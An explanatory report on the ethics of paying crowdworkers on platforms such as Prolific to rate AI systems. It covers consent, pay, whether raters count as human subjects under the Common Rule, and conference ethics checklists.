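# Consent, pay and risk disclosure when crowdworkers evaluate AI systems

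## Who rates AI systems for pay, and how does a study on Prolific work?

Human evaluation measures an AI system by collecting people's judgements of it, such as scores, rankings or reactions after a conversation. Many of these people are crowdworkers, who take short paid tasks through an online platform, usually as self-employed contractors or research participants rather than employees. A crowdworker who judges an AI system or its outputs is a rater. University researchers recruit raters to study how AI systems behave and how people respond to them, and AI companies recruit raters to find out which version of a product people prefer. Both often use Prolific, a London company that has run an online marketplace for paid studies since 2014.

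Developers ask people to rate AI systems because many of the qualities they care about can't be checked against a correct answer. A program can check a chatbot's arithmetic more easily than it can judge whether an apology sounds sincere or whether a worried patient would find an explanation clear. AI systems now do some of this judging too. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used a language model to score simulated conversations with ten AI models, and had human experts review some of the scores. The majority of experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, a Cohen's kappa of 0.667 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect). An automated judge with this level of agreement is useful for scoring large volumes of conversations, but it still differs from the experts about one time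 in six, so people have to check its scores.

In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, written for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) reported that "digital twins", AI stand-ins for survey respondents, estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith tested opinion surveys, not ratings of AI output, but developers who want to know what different groups think of a chatbot still have good reason to ask people in those groups.

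### Evaluation, labelling and production

Human evaluation is one kind of data enrichment, the paid human work that creates, labels or judges data for AI. In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) examined 703 papers that used crowdworkers, published between 2015 and 2020 at three leading conferences on natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language). They sorted the tasks into three types. The largest, at 43%, was evaluation, in which workers judge a text or dialogue, often written by a model, against criteria such as fluency or coherence. In labelling, 34% of the tasks, workers add tags to existing data, for example by marking which words in a sentence are names or whether a tweet is sarcastic. In production, the remaining 23%, they create new data, such as photo captions or translations.

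The types overlap in practice. A tenth of the papers used more than one, often using workers both to write a model's training data and to score its output. A rater choosing the better of two answers does the same task whether the developer reports the choice as a test result or uses it to train the next model, and may have no way of telling which. Scores describe the AI system, but they may also reflect the rater's own interpretation, values or beliefs, as Shmueli and colleagues point out.

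Most evaluation tasks take one of three forms. In the simplest, a rater scores a single output, for example by marking the clarity of a chatbot's news summary from 1 to 7. In another, the rater compares two outputs, such as replies to a customer who wants a refund, and picks the better one. Prolific sells tools for both. *What's New* (Osbourne, 2026), the company's monthly product update, describes a page layout for side-by-side comparisons, and an earlier update by Osbourne describes specialist panels that score AI-generated images, audio and video against set criteria.

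The third form is a live conversation. The rater chats with the system for some minutes, perhaps asking for help with a week's meals, and then answers questions about the conversation. Researchers can't read the chatbot's replies before the rater sees them, as they can with summaries or refund replies, and this difference matters for consent and risk.

### From listing to payment

Suppose a university team uses Prolific to recruit 300 adults in the United Kingdom to compare pairs of chatbot answers about tenants' rights. The team builds its questionnaire in an outside survey tool such as Qualtrics and links it to Prolific. It expects the task to take 20 minutes and sets a reward of £3, or £9 an hour, which is above Prolific's hourly minimum. When the team publishes the study, Prolific sets aside enough of the team's money to cover all 300 places. The reward is fixed, so a rater who needs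 half an hour receives the same £3 as one who finishes in 15 minutes.

Raters must be at least 18, and a third-party tool verifies their identity. When they join, they answer questions about themselves without knowing which answers will later affect their eligibility. According to Prolific, researchers can choose from more than 300 eligibility filters, and only people whose profiles match can take the study. Those people see it on a dashboard, which shows the study's name, description, total reward, estimated time, number of places and compatible devices.

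Raters may have little time to think over a listing before the study fills. Researchers cap the number of places, and studies open to everyone fill on a first-come, first-served basis, according to Prolific's *How are studies distributed?*. Places can run out by the time a rater clicks "Take part" (Prolific, *Why am I not seeing studies or study places available?*).

The study link takes the rater from Prolific to the team's questionnaire, which should open with a consent page. Informed consent means that someone agrees voluntarily to take part, knowing what matters to the decision. The rater consents by clicking a button or ticking a box, and Prolific asks the researcher to keep a time-stamped record of that click with the rater's Prolific ID, a code used in place of a name. A rater who declines goes back to Prolific and presses "Stop without completing". Prolific treats this as a return,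 which means the participant gives up their place in the study, normally without full payment. A return does not affect the rater's account standing, and the place reopens for someone else.

Some studies ask further qualifying questions before the main task. The tenancy team, for example, might want only people who have rented a home in the past year. Raters who don't qualify are screened out, which means their participation ends early. Prolific labels such studies in advance, and under its current system a screened-out rater receives at least £0.10 or $0.14, however long the questions took, according to Prolific's *Can I be screened out of a study?*.

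The rater in Leeds qualifies, reads the pairs of answers, makes the choices and receives a completion code at the end. Entering that code on Prolific submits the work for review. A rater who exceeds the maximum time cannot submit and earns nothing, but timing out does not harm the account.

The researcher now approves or rejects the submission. Approval triggers payment automatically. Rejection means the rater is not paid for the work, and several rejections can damage the rater's standing on the platform. The researcher must give a reason for rejection that fits Prolific's rules. Failed attention checks (questions that test whether the rater is reading) and implausibly fast completion can qualify under specific conditions. If the researcher does nothing, Prolific approves the submission automatically, after 21 days according to its guidance for researchers or 22 days according to *Understanding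 your submission status*, which is written for raters.

A bonus is a payment that a researcher makes on top of the base reward. Researchers can also use bonuses to pay raters who did not finish. The researcher asks the rater to return the submission, then sends the partial payment as a bonus. Prolific does not let participants undo a return, so the rater gives up the claim to the full reward before the smaller sum arrives. Sometimes a rejection also becomes a return. This clears the rater's record, but it brings no pay, and the rater can no longer dispute the decision.

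A researcher's approval of a submission is weak evidence that a person did the judging. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched ChatGPT histories donated by weekly users with an online research platform's records, covering 712,930 submissions. AI assistance appeared in about 1% of them, and 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted ones. Researchers almost always paid for assisted work, even where their instructions had prohibited AI. The low rate is reassuring, though the people who cheat most may not be the ones who donate their chat histories. Half of the assisted submissions involved bounded responses, which the platform's detector for AI-written text does not cover. This is more concerning for rating studies, because scores and choices between two answers are bounded responses.

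### Researchers, platforms and AI companies

Researchers hold most of the power because they write the task, set the reward and decide whether to pay it. Prolific supplies the raters and handles the payments. On top of rewards, it charges researchers a fee of 33.3% for universities and non-profits and 42.857% for companies, according to its page *What is your pricing?*. In the tenancy study, the raters would receive £900 between them and Prolific would receive £300, before any tax on the fee. A company running the same study would owe Prolific about £386. When the task runs in an outside survey tool, Prolific cannot see what raters enter, so it has to rely on raters or researchers to report problems.

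An AI company may run the study itself, pay a university to run it, or have only made the model being tested. In the last case, the company may not know that the study exists.

Prolific has grown quickly in 2026. Osbourne counted over 245,000 participants active in the previous 90 days in the April update and over 350,000 in June's. The July update gave over 330,000. In June, more than 134,000 participants were in the United States and more than 58,000 in the United Kingdom, so over half of the pool lived in two rich English-speaking countries. Sacra's *Prolific*, a profile by an investment research firm, puts the company's annualised revenue at $350 million in April 2026. Sacra attributes the rise to a shift from academic studies into work for AI developers, including evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

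Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, was the best-known platform for most of the past two decades. It opened in late 2005 as a marketplace where employers, called requesters, posted small tasks, and it once had more than 500,000 registered workers, according to Kauffman's *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). Amazon shut it permanently on September 30, 2026, and gave requesters 30 more days to approve or reject finished work, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026). The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* reports that Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the worker advocacy group Turkopticon, blamed the platform's long decline on competition and low investment by Amazon.

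MTurk worked much as Prolific does, with a requester or researcher posting a task and strangers taking it up. According to Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*, Prolific differs in checking identities and making its fee visible, whereas MTurk made it harder for customers to see what workers earned. MTurk supplied the workers for 80% of the tasks in the papers that Shmueli and colleagues surveyed, so much of the older evidence on crowdworkers' pay and treatment describes a marketplace that has since closed.

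Contract annotation firms, such as Scale AI and Mercor, sell clients a finished service. They find the workers, set their pay and check their output, and the client may never deal with a worker directly. Prolific now does some of this business alongside its marketplace. Sacra reports that Prolific's revenue has shifted since 2024 towards work for leading AI laboratories, in which one contract covers participant pay, selection of the pool and quality control. The marketplace's public rules may be a poor guide to what raters on those contracts see.

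### The Belmont principles and ethics boards

University researchers who recruit people work under rules written in response to past abuses. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, American researchers recruited 399 poor Black men with latent syphilis by promising free health care, and withheld treatment even after an effective one existed. In 1974 a US law created a national commission to set out principles for research on people. The commission's Belmont Report of 1979, available on the US Department of Health and Human Services website as *Read the Belmont Report*, names three principles.

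Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as able to make their own decisions, and to protect those whose capacity to do so is limited. In most cases this means that people enter a study voluntarily and with adequate information, which is the purpose of the consent page. Beneficence requires researchers to do no harm, maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. A team that plans to show raters violent chatbot output has to ask whether the study needs that output and how to soften its effect. Justice concerns who benefits from research and who bears its burdens. It would be at issue if people in poor countries read the worst outputs so that customers in rich countries could have a safer product.

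An ethics board, a committee that reviews research on people, applies these principles to particular studies. American universities call it an institutional review board (IRB), and British ones call it a research ethics committee. A researcher submits a plan for recruitment, consent, payment and data handling, and the board approves it, asks for changes or rejects it. York University (2023) advises researchers that crowdsourcing platforms should generally be used for minimal-risk research, meaning research no riskier than daily life or routine examinations and tests. It expects a strong justification for studies of highly sensitive topics or vulnerable groups. Comparing answers about tenancy law would easily meet the minimal-risk standard, but asking raters to discuss their own depression with an untested chatbot would not.

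Prolific leaves it to the researcher's institution to decide whether a study meets its ethical requirements. Organisations outside universities may have ethics committees, but an AI company running its own rating study may not. Even at a university, an ethics committee's authority over such a study depends on whether raters count as research subjects, which is open to dispute for many rating tasks.

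## Are raters research subjects, workers or both?

A rater can be both a research subject and a worker. In the United States, what a study collects and what the researchers do with it determine whether a person is a research subject, whether or not the person is paid. Employment law has separate tests for who counts as a worker. The dispute is mainly over which rating studies make their raters research subjects, because the answer can determine whether an ethics board reviews a study before any rater sees it.

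American institutional review boards apply the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), a regulation on human subjects research that many federal agencies share. It covers a study only if the study is research and the people in it are human subjects, as the regulation defines those terms.

### When an evaluation counts as research

HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Most rating studies are systematic because the team plans its questions in advance and analyses the answers by a set method. The definition explicitly includes testing and evaluation, so a study of a finished chatbot can qualify as easily as work on a new one.

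The word "generalizable" excludes more. UC Santa Cruz's *Human Research Protections Program (IRB) Definitions* explains it as knowledge that people intend to apply beyond the population or situation under study. The university counts testing a new or modified programme as research if the aim is to learn whether it works and could be used elsewhere, but not checking an established programme in order to improve it. If a hotel chain asks 200 raters which of two greetings its booking assistant should use, and uses the answer only for that, this is probably not research. If the chain sets out to learn how people in general like machines to greet them, it probably is. The definition depends on what the investigators designed the study to do, not on whether they publish it, so Shmueli and colleagues warn that unpublished work can need review too.

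In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the federal advisory committee SACHRP considers the argument that collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm is not research. It accepts the argument where developers will apply the algorithm only to the original dataset. Where they intend it for a wider community, the committee compares the work to developing a diagnostic test and recommends the same degree of oversight. By that reasoning, most chatbot evaluation would be research, since developers rarely build a chatbot just for the people who test it. However, the committee only advises, and it was thinking mostly of medical records and data gathered from the web.

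### The words "about whom"

The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" an investigator conducting research obtains or uses information in either of two ways. The investigator may obtain information through intervention or interaction with the person, and then use, study or analyse it. Or the investigator may obtain, use, study, analyse or generate identifiable private information, which is private information that the investigator can readily link to the person.

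Most of this definition is easy to apply to a rating study. Interaction includes communication between investigator and subject, and Shmueli and colleagues argue that posting a task on a platform and collecting the answers is enough. Intervention includes changing someone's environment for research purposes, for example by giving some raters a flattering chatbot and others a blunt one. A researcher who puts the scores in a results table has used them. The words "about whom" are harder to apply. A rater who gives a news summary 5 for clarity is a subject if that score is also information about the rater, but not if it is information only about the summary, however long or unpleasant the session was.

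The regulation doesn't explain what counts as information "about" a person, and universities read it differently. University of Nebraska at Kearney's *Does my research involve human subjects?* requires the data to be about the person, not about something else "such as a product or service". On this reading, many ratings of chatbots would fall outside the rule. The University of Washington, which Shmueli and colleagues quote, holds instead that asking people what they think about something usually produces information about them. Loyola University counts a project as human-subjects research if the researchers will make the data public and either interact with participants or have access to identifiable private information. Its test doesn't consider whether the data is about the participants. The same chatbot study could therefore need review at Loyola but not at Kearney.

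UC Santa Cruz gives an example close to AI evaluation. Investigators study how consistently each engineer rates by asking them to score two systems from 1 to 10. The engineers are subjects because the study is about their reliability. If a company collected the same scores to decide which system to buy, the engineers would have a much weaker claim to be subjects. Researchers therefore have to say what they will analyse, as well as what the task is, to settle a rater's status.

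### What a score reveals about the rater

Shmueli and colleagues call the status of crowdworkers a "gray area" and argue that more of them may be research subjects than researchers assume. One reason they give is that workers' judgements can reveal personal information. Deciding whether a post is hate speech may show a worker's political leaning, and labelling emotions may show something of their mood or personality. The time taken can also be informative, and MTurk supplied it to researchers automatically. Shmueli and colleagues rate the risk of exposing sensitive information as low for objective labelling, medium for evaluation and high for tasks in which workers write their own text.

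Ratings can reveal something about the raters, but so can almost anything people do, which makes this a poor test of who is a subject. If every possible inference made data "about" a person, the phrase would exclude nobody and the regulation would have no reason to include it. A more workable test is whether the researchers, or people they give the data to, will draw conclusions about the raters. Shmueli and colleagues stop short of calling all crowdworkers subjects. They worry that such a ruling would have a "chilling effect" on university researchers and put them at a disadvantage against colleagues in industry.

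Their other reason is that a platform gives each worker a permanent ID, linked to an account that holds the worker's name, email address and bank details. Shmueli and colleagues conclude that this ID is identifiable private information, so a researcher who obtains it needs at least an initial review, even for a task as simple as marking nouns.

How well this argument works depends on the platform. On MTurk, a web search for a worker's ID could lead to the person's Amazon product reviews, and from there to a name. A researcher with only a Prolific ID may have no easy way to identify the worker. Some universities are stricter than the regulation's wording suggests. UC Santa Cruz, for example, treats any code that links data to someone's identifiers as identifying. Researchers can avoid the problem by storing a new code that nobody can trace back to the original ID, as Shmueli and colleagues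 recommend.

Another objection is that "about whom" comes before both routes to subject status in the regulation, so even identifiable private information would have to be about the person. SACHRP rejects this reading. The committee wrote that asking whether identifiable information is about someone "was not the intent of the regulatory language" and would needlessly complicate decisions on exemption. Its position supports Shmueli and colleagues' argument where an ID actually identifies a rater, but not for anonymous ratings, because the committee accepted that "about whom" still applies to data collected through interaction.

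### Raters as part of the research team

Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023), in *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, defend a narrower reading of who counts as a research subject. They distinguish information about a crowdworker from information that merely comes from one. They overstate Shmueli and colleagues' view when they say it treats all crowdworkers as subjects, but the two papers do disagree about ordinary labelling.

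Kaushik and colleagues argue mainly from symmetry. The nature of a task depends on what it involves, not on who does it, so when researchers and paid crowdworkers do the same labelling, either both are research subjects or both are part of the research team. Researchers who label their own data are not experimenting on themselves, because the labels help to build a tool for the study and nobody analyses the labels to learn about the researchers. Crowdworkers who do the same labelling are therefore not subjects either. Kaushik and colleagues add that if providing information were enough to make someone a subject, even when the information is not about that person, every member of a medical research team would be one, because colleagues constantly obtain information from one another and use it.

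Kaushik and colleagues anticipate the reply that the law often treats people differently for the same work, for instance when one is an employee and the other a contractor. They answer that such agreements change what people are entitled to but do not turn work into research. This is reasonable as a point about classification. But the researcher chose the project, knows what the texts contain and can usually stop without losing a day's pay, while the crowdworker may have none of these advantages. Kaushik and colleagues accept that people who are not subjects can still face risks, and they rely on labour and workplace safety rules to protect them. Their position is therefore reassuring only to the extent that those rules protect self-employed people working online.

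The argument also depends on the two tasks being the same, and in human evaluation they often aren't. A researcher can mark the names in a sentence as well as a stranger can, but can't replace 300 adults who compare chatbot answers about tenants' rights if the team recruited them because their opinions might differ from its own. When the team reports what British adults prefer, it treats its raters as a sample of a population, which Kaushik and colleagues themselves give as a feature of clear-cut human-subjects research. Their argument is therefore strongest for labelling and for evaluation with a more or less correct answer, and gets weaker the more a study depends on raters' tastes and opinions.

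### Four kinds of rating study

When a team asks raters to score the fluency of machine-translated sentences, Kaushik and colleagues would see the raters as workers assisting the researchers. Shmueli and colleagues would point to the raters' own interpretations and any stored IDs as reasons to treat them as research subjects. The first view is more convincing here, provided the team removes the IDs, because the researchers could have scored the sentences themselves and learn nothing about the raters. Many teams also check how far their raters agree. The study is still about the translations if they do this only to see whether the scores are usable, but it is also about the raters if they go on to ask whether older raters score more harshly.

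Suppose a team shows Americans pairs of chatbot answers about gun control and compares the choices of Democrats and Republicans. These raters are subjects on either reading, because party affiliation is a fact about the rater and the finding is about groups of people. They are still subjects if the team leaves out their names, because data collected through interaction doesn't have to be identifiable for the raters to count as subjects. Leaving out names matters only later, when someone decides whether the study is exempt.

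Provoking unsafe replies is harder to classify. Kaushik and colleagues discuss a study by Xu and colleagues, who asked crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe responses and used the conversations to make safer models. The workers' messages did not seem to be about the workers themselves. But the researchers also produced a scheme for classifying offensive language in what people wrote, so someone could later use the data to infer which workers were inclined to particular kinds of abuse, or good at them. Shmueli and colleagues also class writing text as the most revealing type of task.

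This case shows a weakness in the "about whom" test, which depends on what researchers learn about people, regardless of how the work affects them. Someone who spends an hour getting a chatbot to say cruel things may well have a worse time than someone who compares answers on gun control, yet has a weaker claim to be a research subject.

An experiment on how a chatbot changes its users is the clearest of the four. Researchers might randomly assign people to a chatbot that agrees with them or one that challenges them, and measure their confidence before and after. The assignment is an intervention, the measurements are about the users, and the result is a claim about people. Kaushik and colleagues count studies with this structure as human-subjects research. Some universities now address the situation directly. NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI)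 in Human Subjects*, for example, covers research in which AI interacts with participants, serves as the intervention or manipulates their environment. To the rater, the session may feel just like a product test, with 15 minutes of chat followed by a questionnaire, but the questions are about the rater's confidence rather than the chatbot's quality.

### Two ways to avoid review

Kaushik and colleagues describe two loopholes through which researchers can study crowdworkers without review, while the workers' experience stays the same. In one, one team collects the data and another uses it to study the workers. Williams and colleagues compiled a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, and released it with anonymous codes for the workers who had written the examples. Geva and colleagues later used datasets of this kind to train models to predict who had written an example,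 and to check whether a model trained on some workers' examples did well on other workers' examples.

If one team collects sentences from workers and another later analyses the workers, arguably neither has to go to an ethics board, although a single team doing both would have to. The first team interacts with the workers but analyses only their sentences. The second never deals with the workers and holds nothing that identifies them.

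To close this loophole, Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "or release" to the Common Rule, so that it would cover investigators who obtain information through interaction and then use, study, analyse or release it. A team that planned to publish a dataset from which others could learn about the workers would then need approval before collecting it, even if it removed all names. Releasing data is arguably already a way of using it, especially as Kaushik and colleagues call "use" the broadest of the existing terms, but the new word would still help by removing the doubt.

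A more serious problem is that the amended sentence would still depend on the phrase "about whom". A team could still argue that the ratings it releases are not about the raters, so the amendment would do little without an official explanation of "about", which Kaushik and colleagues also request. The change would also cover many harmless projects, since almost any dataset with worker codes can answer some question about the workers. Most would probably be exempt, but someone would have to process the forms.

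A single team can use the other loophole by splitting its project into two applications. Under the first, it collects all the data but analyses only the task data. It then removes the identifiers and studies the workers under the second. The word "releases" doesn't prevent this, because no data leaves the team. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that boards review linked studies together as a portfolio, as is done in drug development. This would help honest researchers whose questions change, provided they go back to the board when they do. It would be less effective against a team that wants to avoid review, because the board relies on the team to disclose its plans.

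### Exempt research and who decides

Classifying raters as human subjects doesn't usually lead to a long review. The Common Rule exempts some low-risk research on human subjects from most of its requirements, and Shmueli and colleagues expect the vast majority of crowdsourced language tasks to qualify. Two exemptions in the HHS text are most relevant to raters.

One covers research that consists only of surveys, interviews, educational tests or observation of public behaviour. At least one of three conditions must also hold:

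- The researchers record the answers in a way that doesn't allow anyone to identify people readily.
- Disclosure of the answers would not reasonably put people at risk of legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation.
- The answers are identifiable, but an IRB has carried out a limited review of how the team protects privacy.

The gun control study would probably qualify if the team kept no identifiers.

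The other exemption is for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance, and one of the same three conditions must hold. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect, and the researchers must have no reason to think people will find it offensive or embarrassing. One of the regulation's examples is solving puzzles in a noisy room. Fifteen minutes with a polite chatbot would probably fit. A month of daily conversations would be hard to call brief, and a session meant to draw out racist abuse would probably fail the condition about offence.

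Deception limits this exemption further. Suppose a team tells raters they are testing a writing assistant, but measures whether the assistant changes their opinions. The study can be exempt only if the team first told the raters that they would be uninformed or misled about the study's nature or purpose, and they agreed to take part.

Shmueli and colleagues and Kaushik and colleagues say that only an IRB can grant an exemption, although Shmueli and colleagues also quote guidance that allows an official named by the institution to do so. But the regulation requires an IRB to review exempt research only where a limited review is a condition of the exemption. *Exempt Research Determination FAQs*, from OHRP, the federal office that oversees the rule, confirms that the regulations don't specify who decides. OHRP recommends that investigators not decide for themselves, because of the conflict of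 interest. Its *Investigator Responsibilities* advises institutions to name the person or body responsible for the decision, and tells researchers to check with them if a planned change might end the exemption.

Neither the University of Oregon nor NIH lets researchers grant an exemption alone, though this ban comes from the institutions and not from the text of the Common Rule. According to the University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes*, researchers there fill in a self-assessment and a compliance office verifies it, with an IRB member taking part when the rule requires limited review. NIH's *Guideline for Investigator Responsibilities When Conducting Exempt Research* (2026) sets out what investigators must do once they have written documentation of the exemption from NIH's IRB office. The safe course is to get the decision in writing before recruiting anyone.

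### Payment and "prevetted" crowdworkers

Some researchers believe that the rule does not cover studies that pay people. Shmueli and colleagues found this belief in teaching slides from Carnegie Mellon University, which told students that paid labelling needs no IRB approval because it is not an experiment with human subjects. That may be true of a particular labelling task, but not because the work is paid, since researchers routinely pay human subjects for their time and inconvenience.

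A related mistake is to treat a platform's checks as a substitute for review. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 16 AI models follow AI developers' published rules of behaviour. Other AI models did the main judging, but the study also used crowdworkers, paid $14 an hour. The paper includes the checklist that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, requires from authors. To the question about risks to participants and IRB approval, Ahmed and colleagues answered "NA", explaining that they needed no approval because they had used "prevetted crowdworkers from the prolific platform".

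That reason doesn't support the answer. Prolific's identity checks don't show whether a study collects information about raters or what it might expose them to. The checklist also defines "NA" to mean that a paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects, but Ahmed and colleagues had confirmed one question earlier that they paid crowdworkers. The conclusion may still have been correct. If the workers only checked whether a reply followed a written rule, Kaushik and colleagues' argument would support it, and Ahmed and colleagues could have given that reason.

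Mistakes like this are understandable among AI researchers, who often have no training in research on people. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) points out that medicine and the social sciences have worked with ethics boards for much longer. Some universities warn against relying on the platform. The University of Pennsylvania's *Using MTurk in Research*, which also applies to Prolific, explains that MTurk was built to match people with work and pay them, not to protect research subjects. The University of North Texas' *Conducting Research Using Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists Prolific as a platform its researchers may use, but the university's IRB still reviews unusual circumstances case by case.

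Raters who count as research subjects can complain to an institutional review board (IRB), while other raters may have only the platform to turn to. Bailey reports in slides from Stanford University that the university's IRB received more complaints from MTurk workers than from any other research population, most often about rejected work. In one case, a researcher rejected a 50-minute survey that paid $5 because the worker had not ticked a box on the consent form. Bailey advised the researcher to accept all the submissions and pay.

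### Companies without federal funding

The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or otherwise regulate. It also binds institutions that have agreed to follow it, and according to Shmueli and colleagues, virtually all American universities apply it whatever the source of funding. A company that pays for its own rating study is usually outside the rule. Whether work counts as research under the rule depends on an investigation's purpose, not the investigator's employer. A company's experiment on its users can therefore be research on human subjects and still fall outside the rule, because no federal agency funds or regulates it. Shmueli and colleagues also place company studies outside the rule, but their reason, that work in industry is not research, does not fit the rule's definition.

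Working with a university can bring a company's study under review, depending on who does what. UC Santa Cruz considers an institution engaged in non-exempt research when its people collect data by interacting with subjects, obtain identifiable private information or obtain consent. UC Santa Cruz investigators do not have to list outside collaborators who only receive responses without identifying details. The two-team loophole could therefore also work for a company. If its staff ran the sessions and sent anonymous ratings to a professor, the professor's university might have nothing to review.

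Companies are still subject to state and foreign laws, and the Common Rule does not override those that give people extra protection. Much else depends on contracts, platform rules and what conferences ask of authors. The NeurIPS checklist is a weak safeguard because authors may answer "No" if they justify the answer.

A company can also set up its own ethics committee. Its members may understand the system better than a university board would, but they may share an employer with the people who want the results. The Common Rule addresses a similar problem in universities by requiring an IRB to have at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. It also bars members from reviewing projects in which they have a conflicting interest. A company could adopt the same rules, and its committee would then deserve more trust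 than one made up of product managers.

### Review in the UK and Europe

British researchers outside medicine have no direct equivalent of the Common Rule. University policy and grant conditions usually determine whether a research ethics committee reviews a rating study. If a university requires review of all research with human participants, its researchers gain little by arguing over whether raters are people "about whom" they collect information. The Common Rule also covers federally supported research abroad, so it can apply to a British study that a US agency supports.

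Data protection law fills part of the gap for companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart apply to firms as well as universities, and cover information that relates to an identifiable person. A company that stores ratings alongside raters' names therefore has legal duties over that data, even if no ethics committee has reviewed the study. But these duties concern how the data is handled, and don't require an independent reviewer to judge whether the session is too upsetting to run.

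Official bodies are still working out how research ethics should deal with AI. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026) reports that a forum under the European Commission issued a third version of its guidelines on generative AI in research in May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, but universities and funders across Europe give them considerable weight. In the United States, OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) records an exploratory workshop on the ethics of such research and how the risks might inform future policy. A workshop can't change the definition of a human subject, so American review boards still have to interpret the definition's phrase "about whom" for themselves.

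## What do research guidelines require, and do studies comply?

Research teams that the Common Rule doesn't cover may still have to follow a conference's rules to publish there. The leading AI conferences ask authors about ethics review, and some also ask about pay and consent. Institutes and worker groups have written their own standards. These guidelines set different minimum pay rates, and only some cover consent or upsetting content. Compliance is hard to judge because audits of published papers count only what authors reported, which may not match what raters experienced.

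### Duties to act and duties to report

Some guidelines require researchers to meet certain standards, while others only require them to disclose what they did. For example, a team that paid workers $2 an hour would break a conference rule that authors pay the minimum wage, but could comply with a rule that only requires authors to report what they paid.

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics, adopted in April 2023, contains rules for the treatment of participants. In its paper checklist, which dates from 2021, NeurIPS asks authors to describe what they did. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, by Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, described the code as an initial version that would change over time.

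Another large AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), introduced a code in 2021. The 2022 version, quoted by Hawkins and Mittelstadt in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, requires authors to assess and report whether they need ethics approval when they involve human subjects "in direct experiments, or as annotators". ICLR appears to treat annotators as possible human subjects, which avoids much of the dispute over the words "about whom".

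The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP). Authors who submit through its review service, ACL Rolling Review, fill in the *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. This checklist is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist but covers raters in more detail.

Three other sets of guidelines come from outside the conferences. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition whose members include Google, Meta and Prolific, wrote its guidelines mainly for AI companies. *Ethics of Data Work* (Yang, Strippel and colleagues, 2025) proposes principles for academics, based on focus groups and workshops at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. Two of its nine authors belong to Turkopticon, the worker advocacy group. Crowdworkers wrote Turkopticon's *Dynamo guidelines* (2014) for academics who recruited on MTurk. Turkopticon has marked them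 as due for an update, and the platform they describe has since closed.

In the table, entries that begin with "Report" are duties to disclose, and the rest are mostly duties to act.

| Guideline | Consent | Risk disclosure | Ethics review | Pay | Other reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS Code of Ethics | Ask for explicit consent when creating a dataset about real people, or explain why not | No specific rule for participants | Follow the institution's process, or an informal equivalent if none exists | At least the minimum hourly rate where the work takes place | Describe datasets in a structured template |
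| NeurIPS paper checklist | Report whether and how people consented to the use of their data | Report risks, and whether participants knew of them | Report approval, where the study needs it | Report pay; pay at least a national minimum wage | Full instructions and screenshots |
| ICLR code (2022 wording) | No reporting duty | No reporting duty | Assess the need for approval, and report it | No reporting duty | None on raters |
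| ACL Rolling Review checklist | Report whether and how people consented | Report any risk warnings | Report approval or exemption | Report pay, and discuss whether it is adequate where participants live | Instructions, recruitment, demographics |
| Partnership on AI's *Data Enrichment Sourcing Guidelines* (2022) | Not among the five guidelines | Not among the five guidelines | Not among the five guidelines | At least the local living wage | Not among the five guidelines |
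| Yang and colleagues | Explain the purpose and use of the data, before or after the work | Warn about disturbing content and offer support | No rule | Living wage or collective agreement; otherwise the standards of the requester's country | Credit the workers |
| Turkopticon | Open with a consent or introduction page | No rule on upsetting content | Send the ethics board the platform's terms of service | At least $0.10 a minute | Tell workers the expected time and the grounds for rejection |

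NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, but generally not for answering "no" to a question. ACL Rolling Review also accepts a "no" with a justification, but it rejects papers whose authors systematically fail to give either a justification or a reference to the relevant section.

Breaking the NeurIPS code can have more serious consequences. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) reserves the right to investigate at any time, even after publication. Penalties may include revoking the paper's publication status and informing the authors' institutions.

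### Consent, risk and ethics review

Turkopticon's guidelines are the most practical of the seven on what a consent page should contain. Turkopticon asks researchers to give their full names, institution and department, and an email address for the ethics board, since a phone call may cost the worker money. It describes a team studying spam algorithms who didn't identify themselves. Workers began to suspect they were helping spammers get past filters, so they avoided the tasks and posted bad reviews. The page Turkopticon recommends would have told them who was responsible, but not necessarily what the task might expose them to.

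The NeurIPS rule on consent covers only papers that create a dataset "with real data of real people". A rater's messages to a chatbot about her divorce clearly fit, but a score of 5 for the clarity of a news summary may not, for much the same reason that the rater may not count as a research subject. NeurIPS does not separately require a consent page for every rating task.

Yang and colleagues give the most demanding guidance on upsetting content. They recommend warnings, psychological support, extra pay, longer deadlines and breaks, and they tell researchers not to run a project if they can't ensure the workers' well-being. ACL Rolling Review comments that "ideally, the participants should be warned" about offensive content, but it asks only whether the paper reproduces any warning. A team that gave no warning can answer "no" and explain why.

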